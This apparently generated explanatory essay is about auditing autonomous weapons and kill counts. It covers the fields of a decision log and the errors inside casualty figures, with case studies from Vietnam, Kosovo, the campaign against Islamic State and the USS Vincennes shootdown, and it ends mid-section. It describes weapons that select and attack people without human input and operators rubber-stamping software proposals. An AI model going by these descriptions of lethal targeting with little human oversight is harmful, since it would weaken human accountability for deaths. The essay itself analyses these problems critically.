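# Auditing autonomous weapons: reviewing their decision logs and kill counts

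## What it means to audit a weapon's decisions

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some are guns on warships that shoot down missiles, and others are drones that search an area and dive on the targets they find. The weapon's software can keep a decision log, a timestamped record of what the sensors detected, what the program computed from it, what orders arrived and what the weapon did. Armed forces also report how many people their attacks killed. This kill count may come from a person, software or both.

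In an audit, someone who did not produce such a record checks it against evidence independent of the weapon system to establish the ground truth, meaning what actually happened. With older weapons, much of this work consists of asking people, such as a gunner, what they saw and why they fired. The person who launches an autonomous weapon often cannot answer such questions because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, that person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where. The auditor then has to rely mostly on the log.

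### Weapons that choose targets and software that proposes them

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, but the definitions in use are similar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy document usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines it as a weapon that can "select and engage" (attack) targets once an operator has switched it on. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines it as a weapon that picks its targets by processing sensor data, without human input.

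The international lawyer Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that selecting a target is a chain of steps shared by people and machines. For example, an operator tells the weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon then finds a particular vehicle that matches. Either step can go wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the match will miss a bad description.

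A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for human analysts. Sari distinguishes such software from a weapon because at least one human decision comes between its output and any explosion. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, however, some delegations objected that a whole system could fall outside the definition because an operator rubber-stamps its proposals.

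Other weapons fall between these two and are under closer human control. Under the American definitions in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt the attack. The same hardware can fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can run an entire mission with only human supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still approve or abort each attack. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is more contentious. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a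 data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this. The drone's specifications cannot settle the argument, though a record of the mode it was flying in at the time might.

The boundary may also move. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official said the department's current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

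### Who reviews what, and when

Review starts long before any attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, three senior officials in the United States must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. These officials judge a type of weapon on its test results, so their approval is not evidence about any particular strike. The procedure may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rapid update of the directive that sets it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he was worried a revision might compress testing.

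The next checks concern the target. For planned strikes, NATO staff describe a candidate target, assess the quality of the intelligence behind it, and validate it by checking whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. The unit that carries out the strike must then confirm that the person or object in front of it is the one on the list. For fleeting targets, the staff do all this in much less time. With an autonomous weapon, the machine performs the final confirmation after the humans have finished their checks. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the legal duty to verify the target at the moment of launch, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete it before launching.

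After the attack, several groups may review the same log for different reasons. Intelligence staff use it for a battle damage assessment, the military's own estimate of what the strike hit and with what effect, mainly to decide whether to strike again. Officers in the unit look for tactical lessons, such as whether the drone flew too high to see properly. If somebody may have disobeyed an order, disciplinary investigators try to establish who set the search area and who ignored a warning. Lawyers assess whether the attack was legal and whether a commander is liable under command responsibility, which covers crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Engineers look for faults to repair, so they prefer to have logs from many engagements.

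A log that gives engineers what they need can be nearly useless to lawyers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that what a record must contain depends on who is owed an explanation. They make this general point about civilian systems, such as those that decide on credit or welfare. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that logging could help courts establish whether a harm was foreseeable and who was responsible for it.

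### One engagement record, field by field

In an invented case, an officer launches a small drone that attacks by flying into its target and exploding. It is authorized to attack armed people in a strip of farmland for forty minutes. It finds someone, attacks, and transmits all but the last line of the following record just before it explodes. The last line is added later.

| Field | Invented entry | Kind of entry |
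|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:07:32 | Measurement |
| Position | Grid 4172 8836, height 85 m | Measurement |
| Software version | 3.2.1 | Identifier |
| Sensor frame | Thermal image 20417 | Measurement |
| Class label | "Armed person" | Software's judgement |
| Confidence score | 0.91 | Software's judgement |
| Authorisation | Armed persons, area B, 13:50 to 14:30, officer's identity number | Human decision |
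| Weapon release | 14:07:34 | Measurement |
| Reported effect | "1 killed" | Judgement, by software or a person |

The recorded time and position come from instruments, which can be wrong. Clocks drift, and jamming can shift a satellite fix or remove it. An error of five seconds can matter when an investigator has to decide whether an order to stop arrived before or after the drone released its weapon. The recorded position is also the drone's, so working out where the person stood requires combining it with the camera's height and angle.

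A reviewer needs to know the drone's software version, which is easy to overlook. The American directive requires a system to be tested again after any change to its operating state, for instance through machine learning, so a reviewer without the version number cannot tell which tests cover this drone. The reviewer also needs the version number to attempt a replay, which means running the same software version on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the same decision.

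The thermal image is the closest thing to raw evidence in the record, because a second person can look at it and reach a different conclusion. But a single image leaves out whatever was beyond its edges, and it cannot show whether the person in it dropped a rifle and raised both hands a few seconds later.

The class label is the software's inference from what the sensor measured. The camera recorded a pattern of heat, and the software computed that the pattern resembled the examples of armed people in its training data. It could choose only from the labels its designers had given it, so if they included no label for a farmer with a spade, the log will never contain one. Sari similarly argues that even if rocket launchers in general are clearly lawful targets, this does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

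The same computation produces a detection's label and its confidence score, so the score is not independent evidence that the label is correct. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if somebody has compared such scores with outcomes and found that about 910 of every thousand detections scored at 0.91 were correct. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. Scores that were calibrated on a summer test range may no longer match outcomes over a snowy village.

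The authorisation records a human decision, but only to permit attacks on a category of people in an area. The officer never saw this person. In the log of a decision-support system, the same field would hold the approval of one particular target, and a reviewer would want to know what the approver had looked at and for how long. Cobbe and colleagues warn that people who build and run automated systems often fail to record such human steps because they don't realise anyone will need the records. An incomplete record can then lead reviewers to blame the wrong person or component. The log in the invented case has no field for who wrote the description of an "armed person", so if that description was too loose, reviewers will probably blame the image recognition or the officer.

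The weapon release entry is a measurement of an electrical command and does not prove that the warhead exploded. The entries that other people are most likely to quote, "armed person" and "1 killed", are judgements. A drone that has just blown up cannot observe the result, so "1 killed" may come from an operator watching through a second drone, or from a program that treats a lost signal close to a target as a kill. Some weapons do assess their own results. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, carries out its own "kill assessment" without operator input, but its usual target is a missile in flight, and radar can track whether a missile keeps coming. A person lying in a field is much harder to assess.

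### Five claims inside a kill count

"1 killed" reads like one fact. In a count of enemy fighters it contains five claims:

- a person was there;
- that person was a lawful target;
- the weapon hit that person;
- the person died;
- nobody had counted this death already.

Each claim can be wrong separately. The warm shape may have been an animal or a decoy. The person may have been a herder with a rifle, in which case the death should be counted as a civilian one. The explosion may have missed. A confirmed hit is a strike that a reviewer has accepted on the evidence submitted, but it may not have killed anyone, because wounded people can crawl away and recover. If two drones film the same body, two units may each report a kill in good faith.

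Small error rates add up quickly over five steps. If each claim is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If the log entry for each kill makes five claims, and each claim is independently right 95% of the time, about 77 of 100 reported kills would be correct in every respect and 23 would be wrong in at least one. With 99% accuracy per claim, about 95 would be fully correct, and with 90%, about 59. A single unreliable claim can greatly reduce the total. If four claims are right 99% of the time and the fifth is right 70% of the time, only about 67 of the 100 entries would be fully correct.

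Independence is a strong assumption, because real errors tend to cluster. One blurred image can mislead the software about the person, the rifle and the death together. The number of sound records out of 100 could be anywhere from 75, if no two errors fall on the same record, to 95, if all the errors fall on the same few. A reviewer cannot narrow that range without knowing how the errors overlap. Clustering leaves more records sound, but it also makes the auditor's job harder, because an image that misled the software may well mislead a human who has nothing else to look at.

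A weapon's reported kill count can be correct even when many of the entries behind it are wrong, because unreported deaths can offset false entries. A death may go unreported if, for example, the person was under a roof or died in hospital a week later. Suppose a report lists 100 fighters killed, but 23 of those entries are false and the weapon killed 23 other fighters whom nobody reported. The total of 100 is still correct. An accurate total is therefore only weak evidence that the entries are accurate, and accurate entries are only weak evidence that the total is.

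### Four questions for an audit

Whether anyone can audit a given weapon, or a given count, comes down to four questions.

- Does a complete record survive?
- Does the record show why the system acted?
- Does independent evidence support the number?
- Does anyone have the time, the access and the independence to check?

A record can be lost if the weapon destroys its own memory on impact or nobody copies the file in time, and someone can also alter it. Engineers can guard against alteration with a tamper-evident log, which lets a reviewer detect any later deletion or change. But an unaltered log can still contain entries that were false when they were recorded, such as a false label.

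To show why a system acted, a log needs to record the inputs, the software version, the description of permitted targets and the orders in force at the time, as well as the label and the score. A successful replay shows that the software produces the recorded decision from those inputs. It doesn't show that the decision was right, because software that mistakes spades for rifles will repeat the mistake when replayed.

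Independent evidence has to come from outside the system, such as from another sensor, a body, a hospital register, or a name on an enemy casualty list. A second program that reads the same thermal image adds little, as does agreement among a hundred log entries written by the same software version.

Better sensors will not give reviewers enough time, access or independence, which depend on people and institutions. An analyst with a few minutes per strike cannot review it as thoroughly as an investigator with a month. Outside investigators may have enough time but lack the classified files, while officers inside the unit have the files but may have a stake in the result. Cobbe and colleagues caution that more data does not always help, because a reviewer can miss the relevant fact in a mass of indiscriminately kept records. A force could have a flawless log of an attack at a site nobody can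 reach, or thousands of videos of the dead with no record of why the software chose them.

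## Counts reported by people: Vietnam, Kosovo and the war against Islamic State

A fair review would compare a machine's kill count with human counts rather than with a perfect one. People have made such counts for decades, and armed forces have checked them with varying care. Three wars fought by the United States and its allies left enough evidence to judge how well those checks worked.

### Vietnam: a count that became the goal

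The United States fought in South Vietnam against the North Vietnamese army and the southern guerrillas whom Americans called the Viet Cong, or VC. American troops never had permission for a large ground invasion of North Vietnam, so commanders could seldom measure progress by the territory they took. They relied instead on attrition, expecting the enemy to give up eventually if it lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. They needed a number to tell whether this was happening. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary until 1968, was famously fond of statistics, but according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, the military might have relied on them nearly as much without him.

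In Vietnam, soldiers counted bodies after a fight and their commander reported the figure by radio. The American headquarters, MACV, used these reports to estimate total enemy losses. It added 28 losses for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. At the 1967 rate, if a unit invented 100 bodies, the estimate could rise by 135.

Units differed in how carefully they checked body counts. A veteran who served with tanks recalls in *Myth Body Counts Were Falsified* that a senior officer had to verify every report, and that crews sometimes hauled corpses from remote battlefields for an officer to see. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, remembered superiors calling for a figure after a battle and telling him to make one up if he didn't have one. Even an officer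 who inspected the bodies could confirm only that people had died, and some units counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops.

Low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Douglas Kinnard, an artillery general who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find (*Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91*, 2013). Officers also rotated through commands about every six months (*In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, History News Network), so each had little time to build a record that stood out.

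Rivalry can inflate a kill count even if nobody orders a lie. Suppose two battalions each kill 40 enemy soldiers in a month, and one commander reports 40 while the other reports 60. If headquarters cannot check either figure, the second commander looks 50% more effective and gets the promotion. The first must then exaggerate too or fall behind, and officers who benefited from the last count rise to supervise the next one. Once an organisation rewards people for a number, the number becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Ukraine creates a similar incentive by awarding drone units points for their kills.

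Such a target can also distort what people do, even when they report it truthfully. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnamese coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols moved away from waters where they were more likely to meet guerrillas and into crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly. Advisers could learn little about the war from the number of searches, even if it was accurate.

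The best evidence of how officers regarded the body count comes from Kinnard's survey. In 1974 he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and promised them anonymity. About 111 of them (64%) replied, as Frank Jones recounts in the Army War College's journal War Room. Asked about body counts, 61% chose the answer "often inflated". 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with one's own, a "misleading device to estimate progress". Kinnard later told a newspaper that 61% had called the body count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the answer they had chosen.

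Those 61% amount to about 68 generals, or 39% of everyone Kinnard asked. Even if every general who didn't respond thought the counts were honest, many senior officers still acknowledged a failure in their own army. One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. But the survey measured opinion about how often units inflated their counts, so it cannot show by how much.

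The total may not have been far off. *The War in Numbers* argues that American and South Vietnamese troops could not count more than half of the communist soldiers who died, because they died under bombing or from disease, or because their comrades carried them away after a fight. These missing deaths roughly balanced the invented ones, and may have outnumbered them. A writer in *War on the Rocks*, using what is now known of North Vietnamese casualties, puts the error in the American estimates at no more than 15 or 20 percent. The two accounts disagree about the reason. The *War on the Rocks* writer thinks that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing and that officers assessed those deaths conservatively, while *The War in Numbers* says that inspecting bombarded areas was seldom practical. On either account, the total could be accurate enough for planning strategy but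 useless for investigating what one battalion did in one village.

Counts can also be wrong when nobody gains by exaggerating. For about two years MACV understated South Vietnam's combat deaths because the South Vietnamese reports it used left out men who died of their wounds after reaching medical care. Adding them raised the 1966 figure by 26%, from 9,469 to 11,953.

### Kosovo: the missing wrecks

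In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end Serb violence against Kosovo's Albanians. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said afterwards that the alliance could not know how many Serbian troops it had killed (CBS News, 1999). It did count the vehicles it had hit. Vehicle counts ought to be much easier to audit than counts of people, because a burnt-out tank is large and cannot move on its own. NATO troops also occupied Kosovo as soon as the bombing ended, so investigators could inspect the sites.

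A NATO team visited 429 locations that July. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gave the claims NATO made at the end of the war and the revised figures it published that September. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) gave the number of wrecked tanks, self-propelled guns and troop carriers, and *Newsweek* published figures from a draft of the team's report.

| Type of vehicle or weapon | Claimed at the end of the war | Recount, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
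|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 110 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured troop carriers | 210 | 153 | 12 (Hansard) or 18 (*Newsweek*) |
| Artillery and mortars | 449 | 389 | 20 (*Newsweek*) |

The columns measure slightly different things. NATO's recount covered vehicles its aircraft had struck, including damaged ones that might have driven off or gone for repair, while the last column covers only what remained on the ground. Even so, the team found wrecks for fewer than a third of the tanks and guns in the recount and, by the British figures, for about a twelfth of the troop carriers.

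Pilots had originally reported 181 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO sorted them as follows:

- 26 had left a wreck that the team found;
- 67 had support from other sources, such as cockpit video, images from before and after the strike, or informants;
- 19 duplicated another report;
- 9 were hits on decoys;
- 60 were impossible to confirm.

NATO accepted about half of its pilots' claims, rejected 15% and could not settle a third of them. Duplicate claims are easy to make, because a tank that one pilot wrecks on Monday may still look like a tank from the air on Tuesday, when another pilot bombs it and reports a second hit. Staff can catch many duplicates by comparing positions and times. Decoys are harder to catch because each dummy tank has its own position and crater, so someone needs a sharp image or a site visit to identify it. Pilots often bombed from around 15,000 feet, and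 the survey team thought it reasonable to assume that they had mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks and troop carriers.

The argument over the recount became bitter. In May 2000 *Newsweek* accused the military of suppressing the survey team's findings. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) summarised *Newsweek*'s main comparison as 58 verified strikes against 744 that NATO had "confirmed". Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) countered that *Newsweek* had obtained only a working draft from one part of the inquiry. John Barry of *Newsweek* and Stephen Aubin, who had defended the recount in Air Force Magazine, then argued over the details in the magazine's *Letters* (2000).

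They disagreed most about what should count as confirmation. Both accepted that 55% of the validated hits rested on the pilot's report and one other source. Barry wrote that in just over 40% of these, the other source was a satellite that had detected the flash of the bomb. If so, more than a fifth of all validated hits depended on evidence that a bomb had exploded, which does not prove that it hit anything. Aubin replied that the second source in these cases was strong enough to remove all doubt, but did not explain why a flash would be strong enough.

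Barry alleged that the assessors had made a case for only 77 tanks and then reached 93 by relabelling 16 strikes at the last minute. Aubin said the 77 were in addition to 26 wrecks, and that removing 10 double counts gave 93. Aubin's account is more convincing because it matches the breakdown NATO had published the previous September, which listed 26 wrecks and 67 other cases.

Neither of them could prove what had happened to the missing vehicles. General John Corley, who led the recount, said that armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield, and showed video of Serb transporters hauling vehicles away. The ground survey began at least a month after the last of the strikes it examined, by Aubin's account, and up to three months after others. Barry objected that the team had found no drag marks and no debris in the craters, and that nobody would clean out a crater so thoroughly.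 Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 battle tanks in 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a fall of nine, though a government that had just lost a war might not have declared its losses honestly. The evidence favours a number well below 93 for tanks and guns destroyed outright, but it does not rule out that many others were damaged and repaired.

The recount left the answer unsettled despite a large effort. By Aubin's account, 200 people worked on it for nine weeks and had nearly 2,000 pilot reports to examine, or almost a week of one person's work for each report. The conditions also favored an accurate count, because the war lasted only 78 days, the targets were made of steel, and the investigators worked with control of the ground.

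### Islamic State: going to every site

From 2014, a coalition led by the United States bombed Islamic State, or ISIS, in Iraq and Syria. It said it had killed tens of thousands of fighters, and its monthly reports up to late 2017 add up to 466 civilians killed in Iraq. Outside investigators concentrated on the civilian deaths, but when the military records a dead family as fighters, the civilian count is too low and the enemy count is too high.

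For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) checked the claims on the ground. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had bombed during ISIS control in three areas: the centres of two Iraqi towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched for bomb fragments and studied satellite images, and they mapped which houses ISIS members had used. Local officials, security forces or health workers verified the deaths. Most investigations of this kind start from a complaint, so they cannot show how common such deaths are. Khan and Gopal could calculate a rate because they visited every site, whether or not anyone had been harmed there.

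The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so the investigators asked American analysts which strikes belonged to the coalition. The analysts judged 30 to be probable coalition strikes because their log showed a strike within 50 metres of each. Six of those 30 had killed at least 21 civilians in total. Widening the limit to 600 metres gave 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians in total. At either limit, about one strike in five had killed at least one civilian. The coalition's own data implied one in 157, a rate 31 times lower.

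Thirty strikes is a small sample. If they had been drawn at random from all coalition strikes, the margin of error would run from roughly 10% to 37%, and even 10% is about 15 times the official rate. But the sample was not random. It came from built-up places and left out strikes on fighters in open country, where few civilians live, which would push its rate above the national one. Khan and Gopal argue that their choice was conservative in other ways, because it excluded western Mosul, possibly the deadliest place in the war for civilians, and everything after December 2016. The multiple of 31 is therefore uncertain, but sampling error alone cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

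The survey also exposed faults in the coalition's log. An Air Force captain had told the journalists that the military had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. But when the journalists asked about a water plant in Qaiyara, the analysts said the nearest recorded strike was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. In another case, a spokesman explained that aircraft had struck several targets within an hour and that the official log included only one. The coalition's most common reason for rejecting reports of civilian deaths was that it had no record of a strike at that place and time.

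Before the survey appeared, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, had argued that critics relied on scant information phoned in by questionable sources. That objection is weak against a survey whose researchers had walked through the ruins. Jeffrey Harrigian, the American air commander in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required both observation from the air and conversations on the ground. Airwars (2017), a group in London that tracks civilian casualties, noted that the coalition had not commented publicly three weeks after the survey was published.

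### How the dead became fighters

In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family. It posted the video online, describing the target as a car-bomb factory. Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the internal inquiry. A source had apparently confused the family's home with a nearby compound that ISIS had once occupied, and a drone had then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw no weapons but reasoned that ISIS members hide theirs. They saw men open a gate for a visitor and judged this consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but women in the city rarely went out at the time and the heat kept nearly everyone inside.

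The drone was unlikely to film anything that would have counted against the original belief. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it affects reviews after a strike as well as the decision to strike. If officers start from the assumption that everyone in a target is a fighter, they count the dead as fighters until somebody proves otherwise. The Razzos were counted that way for more than a year. Officers had judged the allegation credible within weeks, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public total because of what a spokesman called an administrative oversight. By the time of the later inquiry, the drone footage no longer existed.

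The largest example is Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that American special forces bombed in July 2016. They reported killing 85 ISIS fighters. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a military investigation which concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might also have died. Khan went to Tokhar, collected the names of the dead house by house, and found that the bombs had killed more than 120 villagers sheltering in four homes. The military's investigators had assumed that fighters were there, but survivors said that ISIS had not been near the houses.

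Reports of killing unnamed fighters are also hard to disprove. In April 2016 the military reported killing Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for ISIS, and months later Turkey arrested him. The arrest revealed the error because the report had named him, but no similar event could reveal that a report of killing 85 unnamed fighters was false.

### Reviewing a strike from the air

Khan used records requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Officers had judged the reports credible in 216 of the 1,311, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. Officers closed most allegations before reviewing any video, because the allegations lacked detail or did not clearly match a strike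 in the logs. Reviews that went further often relied on aerial footage.

An aerial camera cannot see through a roof, a tree or the awning over a market stall. When fighting came close, families gathered in one house, which put more people at risk while making the street look empty. The military sometimes treated the empty street as a sign that civilians had left. Some scans for civilians before a strike lasted only 11 seconds. The review after a strike had the same problem, because people who had been hidden from the camera then lay under rubble. Rescuers often waited to approach for fear of a second bomb, so a short video could end before anyone pulled out a body.

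Footage that shows no bodies is therefore weak evidence that a strike killed no civilians. In an invented example, a reviewer starts with a 50% estimate that a strike killed civilians, and brief footage shows no bodies in 90% of strikes that kill civilians. Seeing no bodies should lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 47%. Military reviewers often gave such footage far more weight. In January 2017 a strike in Mosul killed 16 civilians, and officers dismissed the report of the deaths after watching 1 minute and 22 seconds of video in which they saw no civilians. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries by the *New York Times*.

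In many cases the command that had approved a strike also reviewed it, partly because the strike units kept the logs, video and chat messages that a reviewer would need. This let people with a stake in the answer decide how thoroughly to investigate. One special operations unit rejected a report of as many as nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had reviewed its strikes and found no evidence. An analyst who recorded strike imagery told Khan that superiors would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. That is one anonymous account, though the files contain cases in which units could not or would not find their footage.

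Officers in Vietnam had an incentive to report high body counts. Khan's files contain no sign of officers seeking high counts, but an approving officer had good reason to prefer a low count of civilian deaths. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing, and officers recommended full investigations in fewer than 12% of the credible cases.

Captain Bill Urban, spokesman for U.S. Central Command, answered that mistakes happen even with the best technology, that enemies deliberately hid among civilians, and that an honest mistake is not in itself grounds for discipline. He conceded that confirmation bias was "a real concern". He also said that investigators might be unable to visit a bombed site in hostile territory. That reasonably explains the missing visits while ISIS held the ground, but not why investigators so rarely went later, when journalists could.

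The files suggest that those visits might have made the military's death tolls more accurate. About 37% of the credible allegations had come from journalists or aid and human rights groups who had already investigated on the ground, and in those cases the military's tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases that Khan's team checked, the true toll was nearly double what the military had acknowledged.

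## Air defence systems with recorded data: USS Vincennes and the Patriot battery

Automatic records might avoid some of the problems that weakened the military's reviews of its strikes in Iraq and Syria. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots on a battlefield could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations. On this view, a computer records far more than a soldier notices, and faulty memory or loyalty to friends doesn't distort its records. Arkin also argues that machines need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect. His example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

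The Vincennes is a good test of this argument because its computers recorded the encounter second by second. The American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 are a second test, though their records are poorer. Both systems tracked aircraft automatically, but a human crew decided to fire aboard the Vincennes and in the better documented Patriot case, so investigators could question the people who made the decision as well as read the data.

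### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 9:47 its Aegis combat system, which connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles, detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian airliners and fighters shared. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on a scheduled trip to Dubai. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and warned it repeatedly by radio, but got no answer. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 9:54:05, and 38 seconds later the first of two missiles hit. All 290 people on board died.

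Eight seconds after the first hit, the Aegis system assessed a kill. The Vincennes crew then reported shooting down an F-14, and their headquarters passed this on as a confirmed kill. The missiles had hit an aircraft and killed the people aboard, but it was a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655.

### What the tapes held

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Vincennes's magnetic tapes held data from the radar and from the computers that managed tracks and weapons. From these tapes, analysts could reconstruct the airliner's position, speed and altitude, its identification signals, the data exchanged with other ships, and the buttons that many of the operators had pressed. A separate machine recorded the radio warnings.

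The recordings had two important gaps. Analysts could not extract the console actions of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so they could not tell from the tapes which information the three had called up. The inquiry's list of recorded voice circuits also omits internal circuits 15 and 16, which the crew used to pass each other reports about the aircraft. Fogarty had to rely on crew members' memories for much of what they said inside the ship.

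Those memories were badly wrong about altitude. The table compares the tapes with what various crew members recalled.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recalled altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The same operator supplied the recollections at 25 and 10 miles. He remembered the aircraft dropping 4,200 feet, while the radar recorded a climb of 4,550 feet. He testified that he could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. That figure may have been a real reading, because the tapes show the airliner passing through about that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty explained another crew member's memory of the same number this way.

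Several witnesses had reported a descent, but they had worked in the same room and heard the same reports, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have seemed without the tapes. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, were more independent witnesses, and they had also seen the aircraft climbing on their own radar. The Vincennes's recorded warnings to the aircraft give rising altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. Operators were radioing these correct figures shortly before others in the room came to believe the aircraft was diving.

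The crew was also mistaken about the airliner's identification signal. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code, under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The tapes recorded only Mode III replies from Flight 655, but operators had reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

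The recorded button presses show that the officer's assistant responsible for identification selected the airliner's symbol at take-off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft parked there could have sent the Mode II reply, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report, found this plausible but wrote that nobody could verify the signal's source.

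### Why the crew reported a dive

The tapes proved that the airliner never descended before the missiles hit, but they did not explain why Rogers was told that it was descending. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested scenario fulfilment: once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, one operator unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Fogarty also thought that this operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that the inquiry had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports of a descent with the recorded data.

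Thirty years later, the Navy historian Cox gave a different explanation in *The Fog of War* (2018). The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. The computers reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

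Fogarty's timeline gives this account some support. At 9:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the tapes recorded the airliner at about 380. Fogarty had ruled out a confusion of tracks because the data link never gave the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. That excludes one kind of computer error, but a person could still have used an old track number.

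David Evans, a critic of the inquiry writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, objected that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before track 4474 reappeared. This is a good argument that the track did not prompt his first decision. But Rogers then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, so a later report of a dive could still have influenced him. A recording of the internal circuits might have shown whether it did.

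### The inquiry and its critics

A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia on 5 July, and analysts sent their first results on 8 July, five days after the shooting. These results gave the Navy good evidence that the aircraft had been climbing. For the full reconstruction, Fogarty and seven other officers interviewed crews on several ships, held a week of hearings, and combined the testimony with five volumes of data analysis. They reported on 28 July, 25 days after the encounter, which had lasted about seven minutes. The defense secretary approved the findings on 19 August.

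The inquiry corrected the first public account. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

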